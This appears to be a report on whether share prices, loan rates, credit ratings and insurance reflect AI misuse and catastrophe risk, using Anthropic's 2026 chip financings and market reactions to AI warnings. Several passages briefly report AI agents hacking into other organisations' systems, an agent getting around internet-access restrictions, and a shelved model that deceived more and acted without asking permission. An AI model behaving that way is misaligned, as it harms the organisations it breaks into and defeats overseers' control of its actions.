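An event study compares what a share did when news arrived with what it would probably have done otherwise. The researcher first estimates how the share usually moves with the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which examines changes in which shares certain indexes may include, uses the standard formula:

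r = α + β · r(m) + ε

Here r is the share's return on a given day and r(m) is the market's return. β (beta) is how strongly the share responds to the market, α (alpha) is its average daily return when the market is flat, and ε (epsilon) is whatever the market doesn't explain. The researchers estimate α and β from the period between 250 and 30 trading days before the event, so that the news doesn't affect the estimates. The expected return is α + β · r(m), and the abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

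Suppose a developer discloses an accident on a day when the market falls by 0.5%. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the expected return is −0.6%. The share falls by 3%, so the abnormal return is −2.4%. If the share's return typically differs from its expected return by 1.5 percentage points a day, this abnormal return is 1.6 times the usual variation. Researchers normally want about twice the usual variation before they rule out chance. A three-day window would include a slower reaction, but it would also raise the usual variation to about 2.6 points.

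A large abnormal return doesn't prove that the accident caused the fall. *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) points out that the formula measures only the part of a return that market movements don't explain. Other news on the same day, which researchers call confounding news, can therefore produce the same result.

The choice of comparison index also affects the result. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that raises the shares of its rival AMD. An index that includes AMD then rises too, which makes Intel's abnormal fall look larger than it was. An AI accident could instead make a company's abnormal fall look smaller than it was. Technology companies make up a large part of the S&P 500, so if the accident frightened investors about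 all of them, the index would fall too and the researcher would subtract part of the reaction by mistake.

Anthropic's shares can't yet be used in this way. They had traded for only ten days by 3 December, and the standard method needs about 220 days of trading before the event. For now, researchers have to use the shares of other listed developers, suppliers and large shareholders.

### Two days when warnings moved shares

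On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow AI progress to prevent catastrophic harm, and Altman and Musk agreed. US markets reopened on Monday, so the date of the news is unusually clear.

The S&P 500 closed 0.5% lower, while a large semiconductor fund lost 5.3%, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. If the fund usually moves twice as much as the market, the market's fall explains about 1 percentage point of the fund's loss, leaving an abnormal return of about −4.3%.

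Shares in two of the developers, Meta and Alphabet, rose around 2% in early trading, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that communication services, the sector that contains both, closed 2.8% higher. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) explained that investors had begun to separate companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

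Professional investors discussed the essay in the same terms. According to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026), Matt Maley of Miller Tabak thought shares would become less appealing if the returns from AI arrived later than promised. Max Kettner of HSBC called the fears overblown and thought slower building might eventually make AI companies more profitable. Neither mentioned that a developer might have to pay for a catastrophe.

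Other news could also have moved share prices. Oil prices rose, traders saw about a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week, and Altman confirmed that OpenAI would delay its listing until 2027. Higher rates could have hurt technology shares in general, but they don't easily explain why chipmakers fell while Meta, Alphabet and several software companies rose.

Investors therefore seem to have treated the warning mainly as news about spending. If they had concluded only that a catastrophe was more likely, shares in Meta and Alphabet should have fallen. But the essay also proposed a way to reduce the danger, and a slowdown would save both companies money. These larger effects could have hidden a small increase in investors' estimate of catastrophic risk.

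Shares in cybersecurity companies also rose that day, which Asianet Newsable attributed to renewed attention to AI-driven attacks. Investors apparently took the threat of downstream misuse seriously enough to buy shares in companies that sell protection against it.

The same thing happened on a larger scale on 3 December. Anthropic had published four papers on 30 November describing theoretical attacks on two widely used encryption methods. It then joined seven other companies in urging organisations to adopt encryption that could resist quantum computers. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% to a record, three large security companies gained about 13% each, and bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell about 11%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)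 reported that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use.

This fits Singh's view that a dangerous capability can be good for the company that has it. Bitcoin owners lost money when investors saw a threat to encryption, while the developer that had demonstrated the threat became more valuable. But J.P. Morgan had predicted that Anthropic could soon join the Nasdaq-100 index, which would oblige index funds to buy its shares. The shares had already been rising for days, so the papers may have contributed little to the gain.

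### Break-ins, pauses and a shelved model

Investors' reactions to the accidents of summer 2026 are harder to test. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly listed when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, or when Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into three organisations' systems. A researcher would have to look at the share prices of their listed shareholders instead.

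Microsoft is a poor choice for testing whether share prices respond to these risks, because it is so large relative to its stake in OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the stake was worth about $135 billion and Microsoft about $4 trillion. If an accident had cut OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft would have lost $13.5 billion, or about 0.3% of its value, and its shares often move more than that in an hour. The Japanese investment company SoftBank would be a better choice, because its stake in OpenAI is a much larger part of what it owns. A researcher would still have to remove the effect of other news. For example, Anthropic's disclosure came in the weeks when the largest technology companies report their earnings.

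Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August, and Google confirmed an incident in September. Both companies were publicly traded, but a test of their share prices would detect only an enormous loss. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares typically stray from their expected return by 1.5 percentage points a day, an abnormal fall has to reach about 3%, or $90 billion, before researchers can distinguish it from chance. Averaging the reactions to four similar incidents would halve the threshold to $45 billion per incident, still 30 times Anthropic's settlement with authors. If the shares did not move detectably, investors might have judged the incident harmless or cut the company's value by $20 billion because of it.

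Such a test could still rule out a large change in investors' estimates of the risk. In the example in the second section, raising the yearly chance of a company-ending catastrophe from 0.5% to 1% cut the share price by 10%. A fall that large would be visible in Meta's or Alphabet's shares.

OpenAI's decisions to hold back are hard for investors to interpret. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deception than its predecessor and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. An investor could take this as bad news about the technology and sales, or as good news about OpenAI's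 caution. Anthropic released a competing model the same day, just before OpenAI's developer conference, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A fall in SoftBank's shares could have reflected any of these.

Published event studies on AI mostly cover model releases, new products and accidents in other industries, so the share-price reaction to these particular disclosures is unknown. Prices may have moved even though no headlines reported a fall.

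### News about revenue and spending

Bad news about OpenAI's sales had a much clearer effect. On 28 April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed its internal targets for users and revenue. Shares in Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, fell by 4%, and shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell by 3.7%, according to Business Recorder. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 11% in Tokyo, Star-Telegram reported. Shares in Arm, a chip designer that has OpenAI as a customer, fell by 6.3%. In The Star's *Oracle, CoreWeave lead AI selloff on OpenAI growth concerns* (2026), one investment manager said that the effect of such news often spreads to other AI companies, whether or not they deserve it.

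Investors had already been watching this exposure. On 2 February, Oracle's shares rose by about 2% on news that it planned to raise up to $50 billion for data centres, but closed lower after the company said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could pay its bills (Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*). By then, Oracle had lost nearly $463 billion in value since the previous September (Fortune, 2026).

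An informed investor would react more strongly to news about the contracts than to news of misuse, so the stronger reaction doesn't show that investors overlook misuse. If the April report raised the chance that OpenAI would default on its entire Oracle contract by five percentage points, Oracle's expected revenue fell by $15 billion. By comparison, the hospital attack in the first section cost its developer's backers an expected $10 million a year in damages. The April reaction shows that the share prices of an unlisted developer's suppliers and shareholders can reflect bad news about it when the expected loss is large enough.

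### What studies of AI news and accidents have found

Investors respond to advances in AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts companies by how closely their shares follow an index of AI-related returns. The shares that follow it most closely did better than the others, especially around the days when Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI released a major model. A large part of their advantage built up gradually between releases, so looking only at release days would miss it. Share prices could also respond gradually to safety, if investors learn about it a little at a time.

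Heavy trading doesn't necessarily mean investors have changed their minds about value. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines how shares reacted to news about AI agents in early 2026. Around one event in February, trading in shares of service vendors that might lose business to agents rose to about twice its normal level, but only some of those shares fell sharply. Trading in the comparison group also doubled, so the increase is hard to link to this news. The sample is small, too.

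The study closest to the question suggests that AI accidents can cause large losses for shareholders. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) examined incidents at five US financial companies and found an average cumulative abnormal return of −21%. The rest of the industry lost only 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, however, one large fall could account for most of the average. For example, a fall of 80% at one company and about 6% at each of the others would give the same figure. The incidents also occurred in the companies' own businesses, unlike the misuse of a developer's model by someone else.

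Research on cyberattacks has much larger samples and finds weaker effects. Earlier studies often found that shares fell after an incident. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint covering incidents from 2012 to 2022, finds no statistically significant abnormal return across the market after correcting for higher share volatility when news breaks and for the tendency of different companies' shares to move together. Without these corrections, researchers can mistake random price movements for a reaction to the incident.

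The average may still hide losses at some companies. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) found larger share price falls at companies that the public expects to protect private data and in industries more exposed to attack. If shareholders often barely react to an attack on their own company, they have even less reason to react to an attack on another.

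Investors might also demand a higher return each year for bearing the risk, which an event study would miss. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how much companies talked about AI in transcripts of their calls with analysts. Shen argues that AI's growth opportunities lower the returns investors expect, while uncertainty about future regulation raises them. Fear of a catastrophe could add to that uncertainty, since regulators would probably respond to one, but Shen's measure can't separate this fear from worries about privacy or competition rules.

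### Three reasons a price might not move

If tests eventually found that share prices don't react to safety news, that could be because investors think a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, or because they think it is fairly likely but that the developer won't pay for it. They also might not have thought about it.

For a survivable catastrophe, the second explanation works only if investors expect courts to leave most of the victims' losses uncompensated, because a damages award larger than the developer could pay would still make its shares worthless.

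These explanations predict different reactions to different kinds of news. Take the $1 trillion company from the second section and a survivable catastrophe that causes $3 trillion of damage. Suppose investors expect courts to make the developer pay 1% of the damage, and then learn either that the chance of the catastrophe has doubled or that a court ruling has raised the developer's share to 10%.

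| What investors believe | Fall in price if the chance doubles | Fall in price after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly chance is 0.01% | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.1% |
| The yearly chance is 0.5%, but others will pay | About 0.4% | About 3% |
| They have not considered it | None | None |

News about the danger itself wouldn't help researchers choose between the three explanations, because all of them predict a fall too small to detect. A price change after a ruling on liability could show that investors had taken the risk seriously and expected others to pay. But a flat price wouldn't show whether investors had judged the risk tiny or ignored it. To tell those apart, researchers would need evidence of what investors had examined, or would have to check whether prices fell only when newspapers covered a danger the company had disclosed weeks earlier.

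For misuse, the market moves in September and December fit the second explanation best. Shares in security companies rose, which suggests that investors expected more attacks, but Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic rose too. This is weak evidence, because there was so much other news on both days. The interviews suggest that investors don't consider extinction risk. There is least evidence about a survivable catastrophe that bankrupts a developer, the case in which a discount would make the most sense.

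A ruling in the lawsuit over OpenAI's agents, or in the suit that the four advocacy groups filed in November, could provide the missing test. Researchers will be able to apply the standard method to Anthropic's shares from about November 2027, when they will have traded for a full year.

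## What do lenders and rating agencies charge for?

If financiers charge for catastrophe risk at all, the charge should be easiest to find in the price of loans, because lenders gain less than shareholders from a developer's success and so have more reason to worry about its disasters. A new model that raises both the chance of a catastrophe and expected growth may leave a shareholder no worse off, but a lender still earns only the agreed interest. When Anthropic's junior debt was yielding about 8.5%, thezvi thought the yield fair compared with other bonds, but argued that anyone who agreed should much prefer the shares.

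### How a lender sets a rate

A lender starts with the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that the borrower fails to pay in a given year. It then estimates the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan it would not recover. The credit spread is roughly:

s ≈ PD × LGD + premium

The premium pays the lender for uncertainty and for holding a loan that may be hard to sell. If a borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting each year and the lender expects to recover 40% of its money after a default, the expected loss is 1.2% of the loan a year. A lender that wants another percentage point for uncertainty charges 2.2 points above the benchmark rate.

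Collateral, which is property the lender can seize, reduces the loss given default and lets the lender collect before the victims of an accident do. In the first section's example of a $90 billion judgment, lenders without collateral lost about $1.8 billion. With enough collateral, they would have lost nothing, and the victims would have borne that loss in addition to their own.

With a guarantee, the lender loses money only if both the borrower and the guarantor fail to pay. If the borrower has a 2% chance of default and the guarantor would also fail to pay in one of every 20 such cases, the lender's chance of not being repaid falls to 0.1%. Lenders also use covenants, which are promises in the loan agreement, such as a limit on further borrowing. If the borrower breaks one, the lenders can demand repayment or better terms before the borrower runs out of money.

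A credit rating is an agency's opinion, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay. Grades of BBB- and above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". The rating affects who can lend as well as what they charge, because many insurers and pension funds face strict limits on buying junk bonds. The US market for high-grade corporate bonds is worth $8.6 trillion and the junk market about $1.7 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. A company that is downgraded from BBB- to BB+ may therefore have to pay noticeably more to borrow, even if its chance of default has hardly changed.

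### Anthropic's two chip financings

Separate companies owe most of the debt that pays for Anthropic's chips. They buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, reconstructed the $35 billion June deal from the other parties' securities filings. Broadcom had disclosed a guarantee of up to $29 billion, but the interest rates came only from press reports. Those reports agree, with 许 (2026), in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, and CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion* both giving the same yields as the first section, 5.75% and about 8.5%.

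If Broadcom had to pay, it could take over the lease or sell the racks of chips to recover some of the money. Its exposure grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as Anthropic makes its payments over five years. As capefearadvisors points out, none of the filings includes a resale value for used chips.

In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced the $63 billion deal and confirmed that Broadcom's support equals the full amount of the senior debt. They did not publish the split between senior and junior debt. Khaleej Times put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, citing two people familiar with the matter. CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* reports more than $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, with the junior debt yielding more than 10%.

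| Borrowing | Reported price | Protection if Anthropic cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| June senior debt | 5.75% | Broadcom's guarantee, up to $29 billion |
| June junior debt, about $4.4 billion | About 8.5% | Whatever the chips fetch after senior lenders are whole |
| October senior debt, about $43.5 billion | More than the banks first accepted | Broadcom's guarantee for the full amount |
| October junior debt, $18 billion | Over 10% | Whatever the chips fetch after senior lenders are whole |
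| Bank credit line, up to $15 billion | 0.75 to 1.25 points above a benchmark, at investment grade | Guarantees and collateral, until Anthropic earns two investment-grade ratings |

Junior lenders thus got a yield at least 1.5 percentage points higher in October than in June. Between those months, OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. But interest rates had also risen, and Blackstone was financing about four times as much junior debt. Investors would have wanted a higher yield for those reasons even without the hacking incidents.

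### What fits inside 2.75 points

Junior lenders in the June deal earn an extra 2.75 percentage points, both because they rank below the senior lenders and because they have no guarantee. Separating the two effects would require the yield on an unguaranteed senior loan to Anthropic, which nobody has published.

A charge for catastrophe could easily be part of the gap. Suppose two junior lenders each see a 2% yearly chance that Anthropic defaults for ordinary reasons and expect to recover 40% of their money if it does. One has never considered catastrophe. The other also accepts the second section's 0.5% yearly hazard and expects to recover nothing if the catastrophe happens.

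| Part of the gap | Lender who ignores catastrophe | Lender who charges for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary default | 1.20 points | 1.20 points |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0.50 points |
| Premium for uncertainty and other risks | 1.55 points | 1.05 points |
| Total | 2.75 points | 2.75 points |

Both lenders would buy the debt at the same price, but the gap between the junior and senior yields makes very high estimates of catastrophe risk implausible. A junior lender who saw a 5% yearly chance of losing everything in a catastrophe would need about 5 percentage points of extra yield for that risk alone, and would have turned the deal down. The risk of a catastrophe that bankrupted both Broadcom and Anthropic is harder to detect from the gap, because senior lenders would charge for it too, and subtracting one yield from the other would remove most of that charge.

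The length of a loan also matters. A 0.5% yearly hazard adds up to a chance of about 2.5% over a five-year lease, whereas a shareholder's claim continues indefinitely. On a short loan, however, catastrophe can make up a larger share of the total risk. Anthropic had about $96 billion in cash before its offering, as NDTV Profit reported, and raised more than $107 billion in November. Nearly $70 billion of its commitments fall due over the following 12 months. A lender who expects repayment within two years has little to fear from bills due in the 2030s, so more of the remaining risk comes from sudden events such as an accident, a shutdown order or a collapse in funding. Anthropic has issued neither two-year nor ten-year bonds, but the yield on a two-year bond would reveal more about catastrophe risk than the yield on a ten-year one.

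### The bank credit line

Banks first gave Anthropic a credit line of $2.5 billion in May 2025, according to Finance News Network's *Anthropic secures US$2.5bn credit facility as Wall Street deepens AI investment spree* (2025). In September 2026, a group led by Morgan Stanley increased it to $15 billion for five years. The interest margin is 0.75 percentage points if Anthropic is rated A and 1.25 points if it is rated BBB-, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the difference would cost it $75 million a year.

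With terms like these, banks leave much of the repricing to the rating agencies. If tests showed that a new model was unusually dangerous but the agencies did not change Anthropic's rating, its margin would stay the same. The banks would also give up their guarantees and collateral once two of the three largest agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) rated the company investment grade. Their claims would then rank no higher than those of accident victims. If the agencies overlooked catastrophe risk, the banks could end up charging less for it while giving up their best protection against it.

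The margin may not even cover the ordinary risk of lending to Anthropic, because banks often use credit lines to win other work. Morgan Stanley was also a lead underwriter of Anthropic's share offering. An illustrative 1% fee on that $81.3 billion offering would exceed four years of margin on the full credit line at BBB-, though 22 underwriters shared the work. A bank that wants such fees has reason to accept a low margin whatever it thinks about misuse.

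### The ratings and the evidence behind them

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller competitor of the three large agencies, rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one notch below investment grade. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026) summarises how KBRA reached this rating, based on documents the Financial Times had seen. Anthropic supplied its revenue, adjusted operating income and a second-quarter forecast, but not its free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) or EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and depreciation). KBRA estimated both and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. According to 许, KBRA also lacked detailed terms for up to $42 billion of convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares, which Anthropic might issue to pay for chips leased from Broadcom.

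None of the reported inputs concerned misuse, safety incidents or liability. KBRA may still have discussed these with the deal's investors, since it issues some ratings privately. KBRA's *Unpublished Ratings* explains that every new rating comes with a written report. But KBRA had to estimate even its client's cash flow, so it probably had little evidence for estimating the client's catastrophe risk.

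The accounts differ on the outlook, which indicates where a rating may go next. 许 describes it as stable and CoinGape as positive. CoinGape also reports a positive outlook on the junior debt in the October deal, so KBRA may have raised the outlook between the two financings. If so, KBRA became more optimistic while developers were disclosing break-ins by their own models. Anthropic's revenue was also growing fast then, and had beaten the forecast KBRA received.

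Morningstar DBRS, another smaller agency, gave the October financing a BB rating, one notch below KBRA's. CoinGape, which reported the rating, did not give the agency's reasons.

Moody's, S&P and Fitch had still not published ratings of Anthropic in late November. Bankers for Anthropic and OpenAI had been pressing for quick investment-grade ratings since at least September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). Blackstone had expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating, but in October it told investors that a junk rating was possible, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). Blackstone's warning is more credible because it was financing the junior debt at the time and had a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

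GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* compares the pressure on rating agencies now with the pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high grades to mortgage investments that later failed. Its main concern is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI yet produces much free cash flow. It also raises the question of how the agencies will apply their environmental and social standards to AI developers. It names fossil fuel use and job losses as harms but does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

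### What bond investors say they fear

Hindustan Times (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that bond-fund managers expected the large agencies to rate Anthropic in the BB range. Their main concern was roughly $900 billion of spending commitments, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management asked how anyone could correctly price a company with commitments that large. Computing and infrastructure took about 58% of Anthropic's revenue, and the company had not shown that it could make lasting profits. NDTV Profit adds that bond investors disliked Anthropic's dependence on a single line of business.

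They also worried about circular financing. Broadcom guarantees loans that pay for Broadcom's own chips, and Nvidia has made similar arrangements. If Anthropic's customers disappeared, Broadcom could lose future chip sales and have to repay the lenders at the same time. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management said that Anthropic's current balance sheet supported an investment-grade rating, according to a news agency report in The Business Times. He thought the rating agencies' decision would depend on the timing of Anthropic's commitments, its short history and these circular relationships.

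Trzcinka and Manchuck did not mention misuse or catastrophe, but reporters had asked them about a bond rating, and an investor giving a quick answer will talk about the $900 billion first. A more open question produced similar answers. At a conference on AI finance in 2026, a moderator from The Information asked a panel of financiers which risks worried them. The panel was nearly silent at first. Martin Fichtner of the Singaporean fund Temasek then wondered whether growth in demand would keep accelerating, and Jim Prusko of the investment firm Magnetar mentioned regulation and political opposition to data centres. Morningstar DBRS evidently takes that opposition seriously too, since its *Consider Credit Fundamental Ratings Monthly Briefing August 2026* (2026) includes an article on how it affects the ratings of construction projects.

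Prusko's answer shows how lenders might charge for misuse without naming it. If someone used a model in a serious attack, legislators might restrict AI or refuse permission for new data centres. A lender who charges for the risk of regulation is therefore charging for some of the consequences of misuse. But that lender would charge careful and careless developers the same rate, unless the new rules treated them differently.

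### Ratings of other developers

SpaceX received higher ratings than Anthropic. Soon after its June listing, it was rated Baa1 by Moody's, BBB+ by S&P and BBB by Fitch, GlobalCapital reported. Moody's Baa1 is equivalent to BBB+, three notches above KBRA's grade for Anthropic. SpaceX was making losses, but it had $94 billion in cash against $66 billion of liabilities, and it also earns money from rockets and satellites. The ratings alone don't show how much weight the agencies gave to Grok, but SpaceX was rated investment grade despite investigations into sexually abusive images made with it.

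Bond investors soon seemed less confident than the rating agencies. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June, and their price fell so far once trading began that it stunned lenders, according to The Business Times. The article does not explain the fall. Because these bonds trade, researchers can compare their spreads with those of similarly rated companies when news about Grok breaks. This is much harder to do with Anthropic's privately placed debt.

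OpenAI obtained a $4 billion credit line in October 2024 from banks including JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Morgan Stanley and HSBC. No large agency has published a credit rating for OpenAI. Microsoft has long held the highest rating, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are rated a few notches lower. These four companies earn so much from their other businesses that lenders would expect repayment even after a very expensive AI accident.

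### Why guaranteed lenders have little reason to look

Several banks nearly dropped out of the October deal. wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, attributes their doubts to rising interest rates and turbulence at AI companies. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called the banks over a weekend, offered more interest and widened Broadcom's guarantee. ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд* also describes extra assurances that would protect the banks if Anthropic could not repay.

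The turbulence might have included safety problems, since OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model in September. But the banks did not need to decide how likely a catastrophe was, because Broadcom's guarantee covers a default whether it is caused by overspending, a lawsuit or a biological attack.

Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe that bankrupts Anthropic is 0.5%, that Broadcom would still pay the senior lenders in 95% of such cases, and that lenders Broadcom doesn't pay would recover nothing. Senior lenders in the October deal would lose an average of 0.025% a year, or about $11 million on $43.5 billion. Junior lenders would lose an average of 0.5%, or $90 million on $18 billion. That is about eight times as much in total and 20 times as much per dollar lent. Blackstone, whose funds hold $9 billion of the junior debt, would therefore have more reason than any other lender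 to read Anthropic's safety reports.

Most of the remaining risk on the senior debt has moved to Broadcom. If both of its guarantees reached their maximum at once, Broadcom would be responsible for about $72.5 billion. At a 0.5% annual hazard, its expected loss would then be about $360 million a year before any recovery from the chips. Broadcom can recoup this through its chip prices, so the cost of Anthropic's risk may be built into a supply contract that outsiders never see. Broadcom is worth roughly $1.6 trillion and could probably pay, but Khaleej Times reports that Moody's has warned that the company's risk would rise if it backed several such deals in a short time.

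The guarantee is least reliable in a catastrophe that affects the whole industry. If governments responded to a disaster by halting the training of advanced models, Anthropic might stop paying its leases, the resale value of the chips would fall, and Broadcom would lose orders from its other AI customers. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the events that make the borrower likely to default also weaken the protection. If Broadcom's chance of failing to pay rose from 5% to 20%, the senior lenders' expected loss would quadruple to 0.1% a year. That is still small, so even a well-informed bank might charge little for it.

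### Safety conditions in loan agreements

The reported terms of the $15 billion credit line cover guarantees, collateral and interest. The Business Times mentions no condition on how Anthropic tests or releases its models. Corporate loan agreements usually require the borrower to obey the law and tell lenders about major lawsuits, and they often treat a large unpaid judgment as a default. These clauses would help the banks after misuse had led to a lawsuit or an investigation.

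Lenders could write conditions that apply earlier, such as requiring prompt notice of serious safety incidents or an outside check of the developer's safeguards before each major release. Companies already take out sustainability-linked loans, whose interest rate changes when the borrower meets or misses an environmental target, typically by a few hundredths of a percentage point. A change of 0.05 points on Anthropic's full credit line would be worth $7.5 million a year. That would hardly influence a company with revenue of nearly $17 billion a quarter, but the notice requirement could still give lenders information they don't get now.

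### The borrowers who get attacked

Credit analysts do consider misuse as a risk to its victims. In a report of 26 May 2026, S&P examined how AI-enabled cyberattacks could affect the companies it rates. According to Cybersecurity Dive, S&P's analysts thought companies should review their defences whether or not Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a real turning point. They listed ways an attack can weaken a borrower, including repair costs, interrupted business, failures at suppliers, more expensive insurance, new regulation and a damaged reputation. They also warned that AI agents can turn a single point of entry into an outage across many systems.

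In the hospital example, this kind of analysis would raise the network's borrowing costs. Suppose the network owes $3 billion and S&P lowers its rating after the attack. If lenders then want another 0.5 percentage points to refinance the debt, the network pays $15 million more a year. Lenders would be charging the victim for downstream misuse, and the developer's interest wouldn't change unless its own rating did.

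S&P also considers whether the people who oversee a company's use of AI have real operational authority or can only advise. An agency could ask the same question about a developer. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that someone there can stop a release. But a rating might not reward such authority, because delaying a product reduces the cash available to repay lenders in the near term.

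A bank that lends to both AI developers and hospitals has more reason to care about misuse than a bank that lends to only one of them. Like investors who own the whole market, it could lose money on its loans to the victims even if the developer repaid in full. Citi, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley have all joined credit lines for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and large banks also lend to many companies that a misused model could harm. To find out how much such a bank might lose, a supervisor would have to add up its loans to developers, their suppliers and their potential victims.

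Existing rules encourage banks to consider each loan separately. International capital standards generally let a bank treat a loan with a qualifying guarantee as if it had lent to the guarantor. A bank that could apply this to the chip loans would hold capital against the risk that Broadcom fails, but no extra capital for the dangers of Anthropic's models. The Bank of England has looked at the wider connections, but its concern was share prices rather than dangerous models. In December 2025 it warned that AI companies' growing links with credit markets could lead to losses on loans if AI share prices fell sharply.

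## Why do insurers exclude AI risk, and what do they still cover?

Broadcom took on the risk that Anthropic would default partly because the loans paid for Broadcom's chips. An insurer gets only the premium for taking on a developer's risk, so it has to judge whether the premium will cover the claims. Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their ordinary policies.

### What makes a risk insurable

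Insurers can price a risk most easily when they have records of past losses, when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely, when they know the most they might have to pay, and when being insured doesn't make customers much less careful. House fires meet these conditions fairly well, but AI misuse and AI catastrophes don't.

The records of misuse are short and soon out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that publicly recorded incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period, though the paper warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. It adds that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that pace, the agents behind last year's claims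 could complete tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can. The worst incidents have also become more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

Insurers have no claims records for an AI catastrophe. They may still be able to insure against one, since nuclear insurers were pricing accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data, according to Trout and colleagues. But a reactor design stays in use for decades, which gives engineers more time to study it than they have with a frontier AI model.

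An insurer can easily set its maximum loss on one policy, because the policy has a limit, but setting a maximum across all the policies it has sold is much harder. After the attack in the hospital example, one insurer might have to pay for the network's lost records, patients' malpractice claims and a suit against the directors, under three policies that don't mention AI. Cover that exists only because a policy neither names nor excludes a risk is called silent cover. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

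The last condition, limited moral hazard, is easier for large developers to meet. A company worth $1 trillion with $300 million of insurance would still bear nearly all of a large loss, so the policy would do little to make it less careful. Insurers have more trouble telling careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer would cost an insurer $2 million a year in claims and a careless one $10 million. If the insurer can't tell them apart and charges each $6 million, the careful developer may decline to buy, and the insurer would then lose $4 million a year on the careless one.

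Criminal misuse involves a third party whom the insurer can't inspect. Insurance can also change the criminal's behaviour, for example by encouraging larger ransom demands of insured victims. Trout and colleagues call this third-party moral hazard and expect that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse, as they have with cyberattacks.

### Ten thousand claims from one fault

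AI risk most clearly fails the condition that claims be independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses $1 million of cover each against AI model errors, and each business has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than about $126 million only once in 200 years.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and their claims can arise only from a single fault that has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

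European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If investors want an 8% annual return on the capital the insurer holds beyond its expected claims, the two portfolios need very different premiums.

| | Unrelated claims | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | About $1 billion |
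| Claims in the worst year in 200 | About $126 million | $10 billion |
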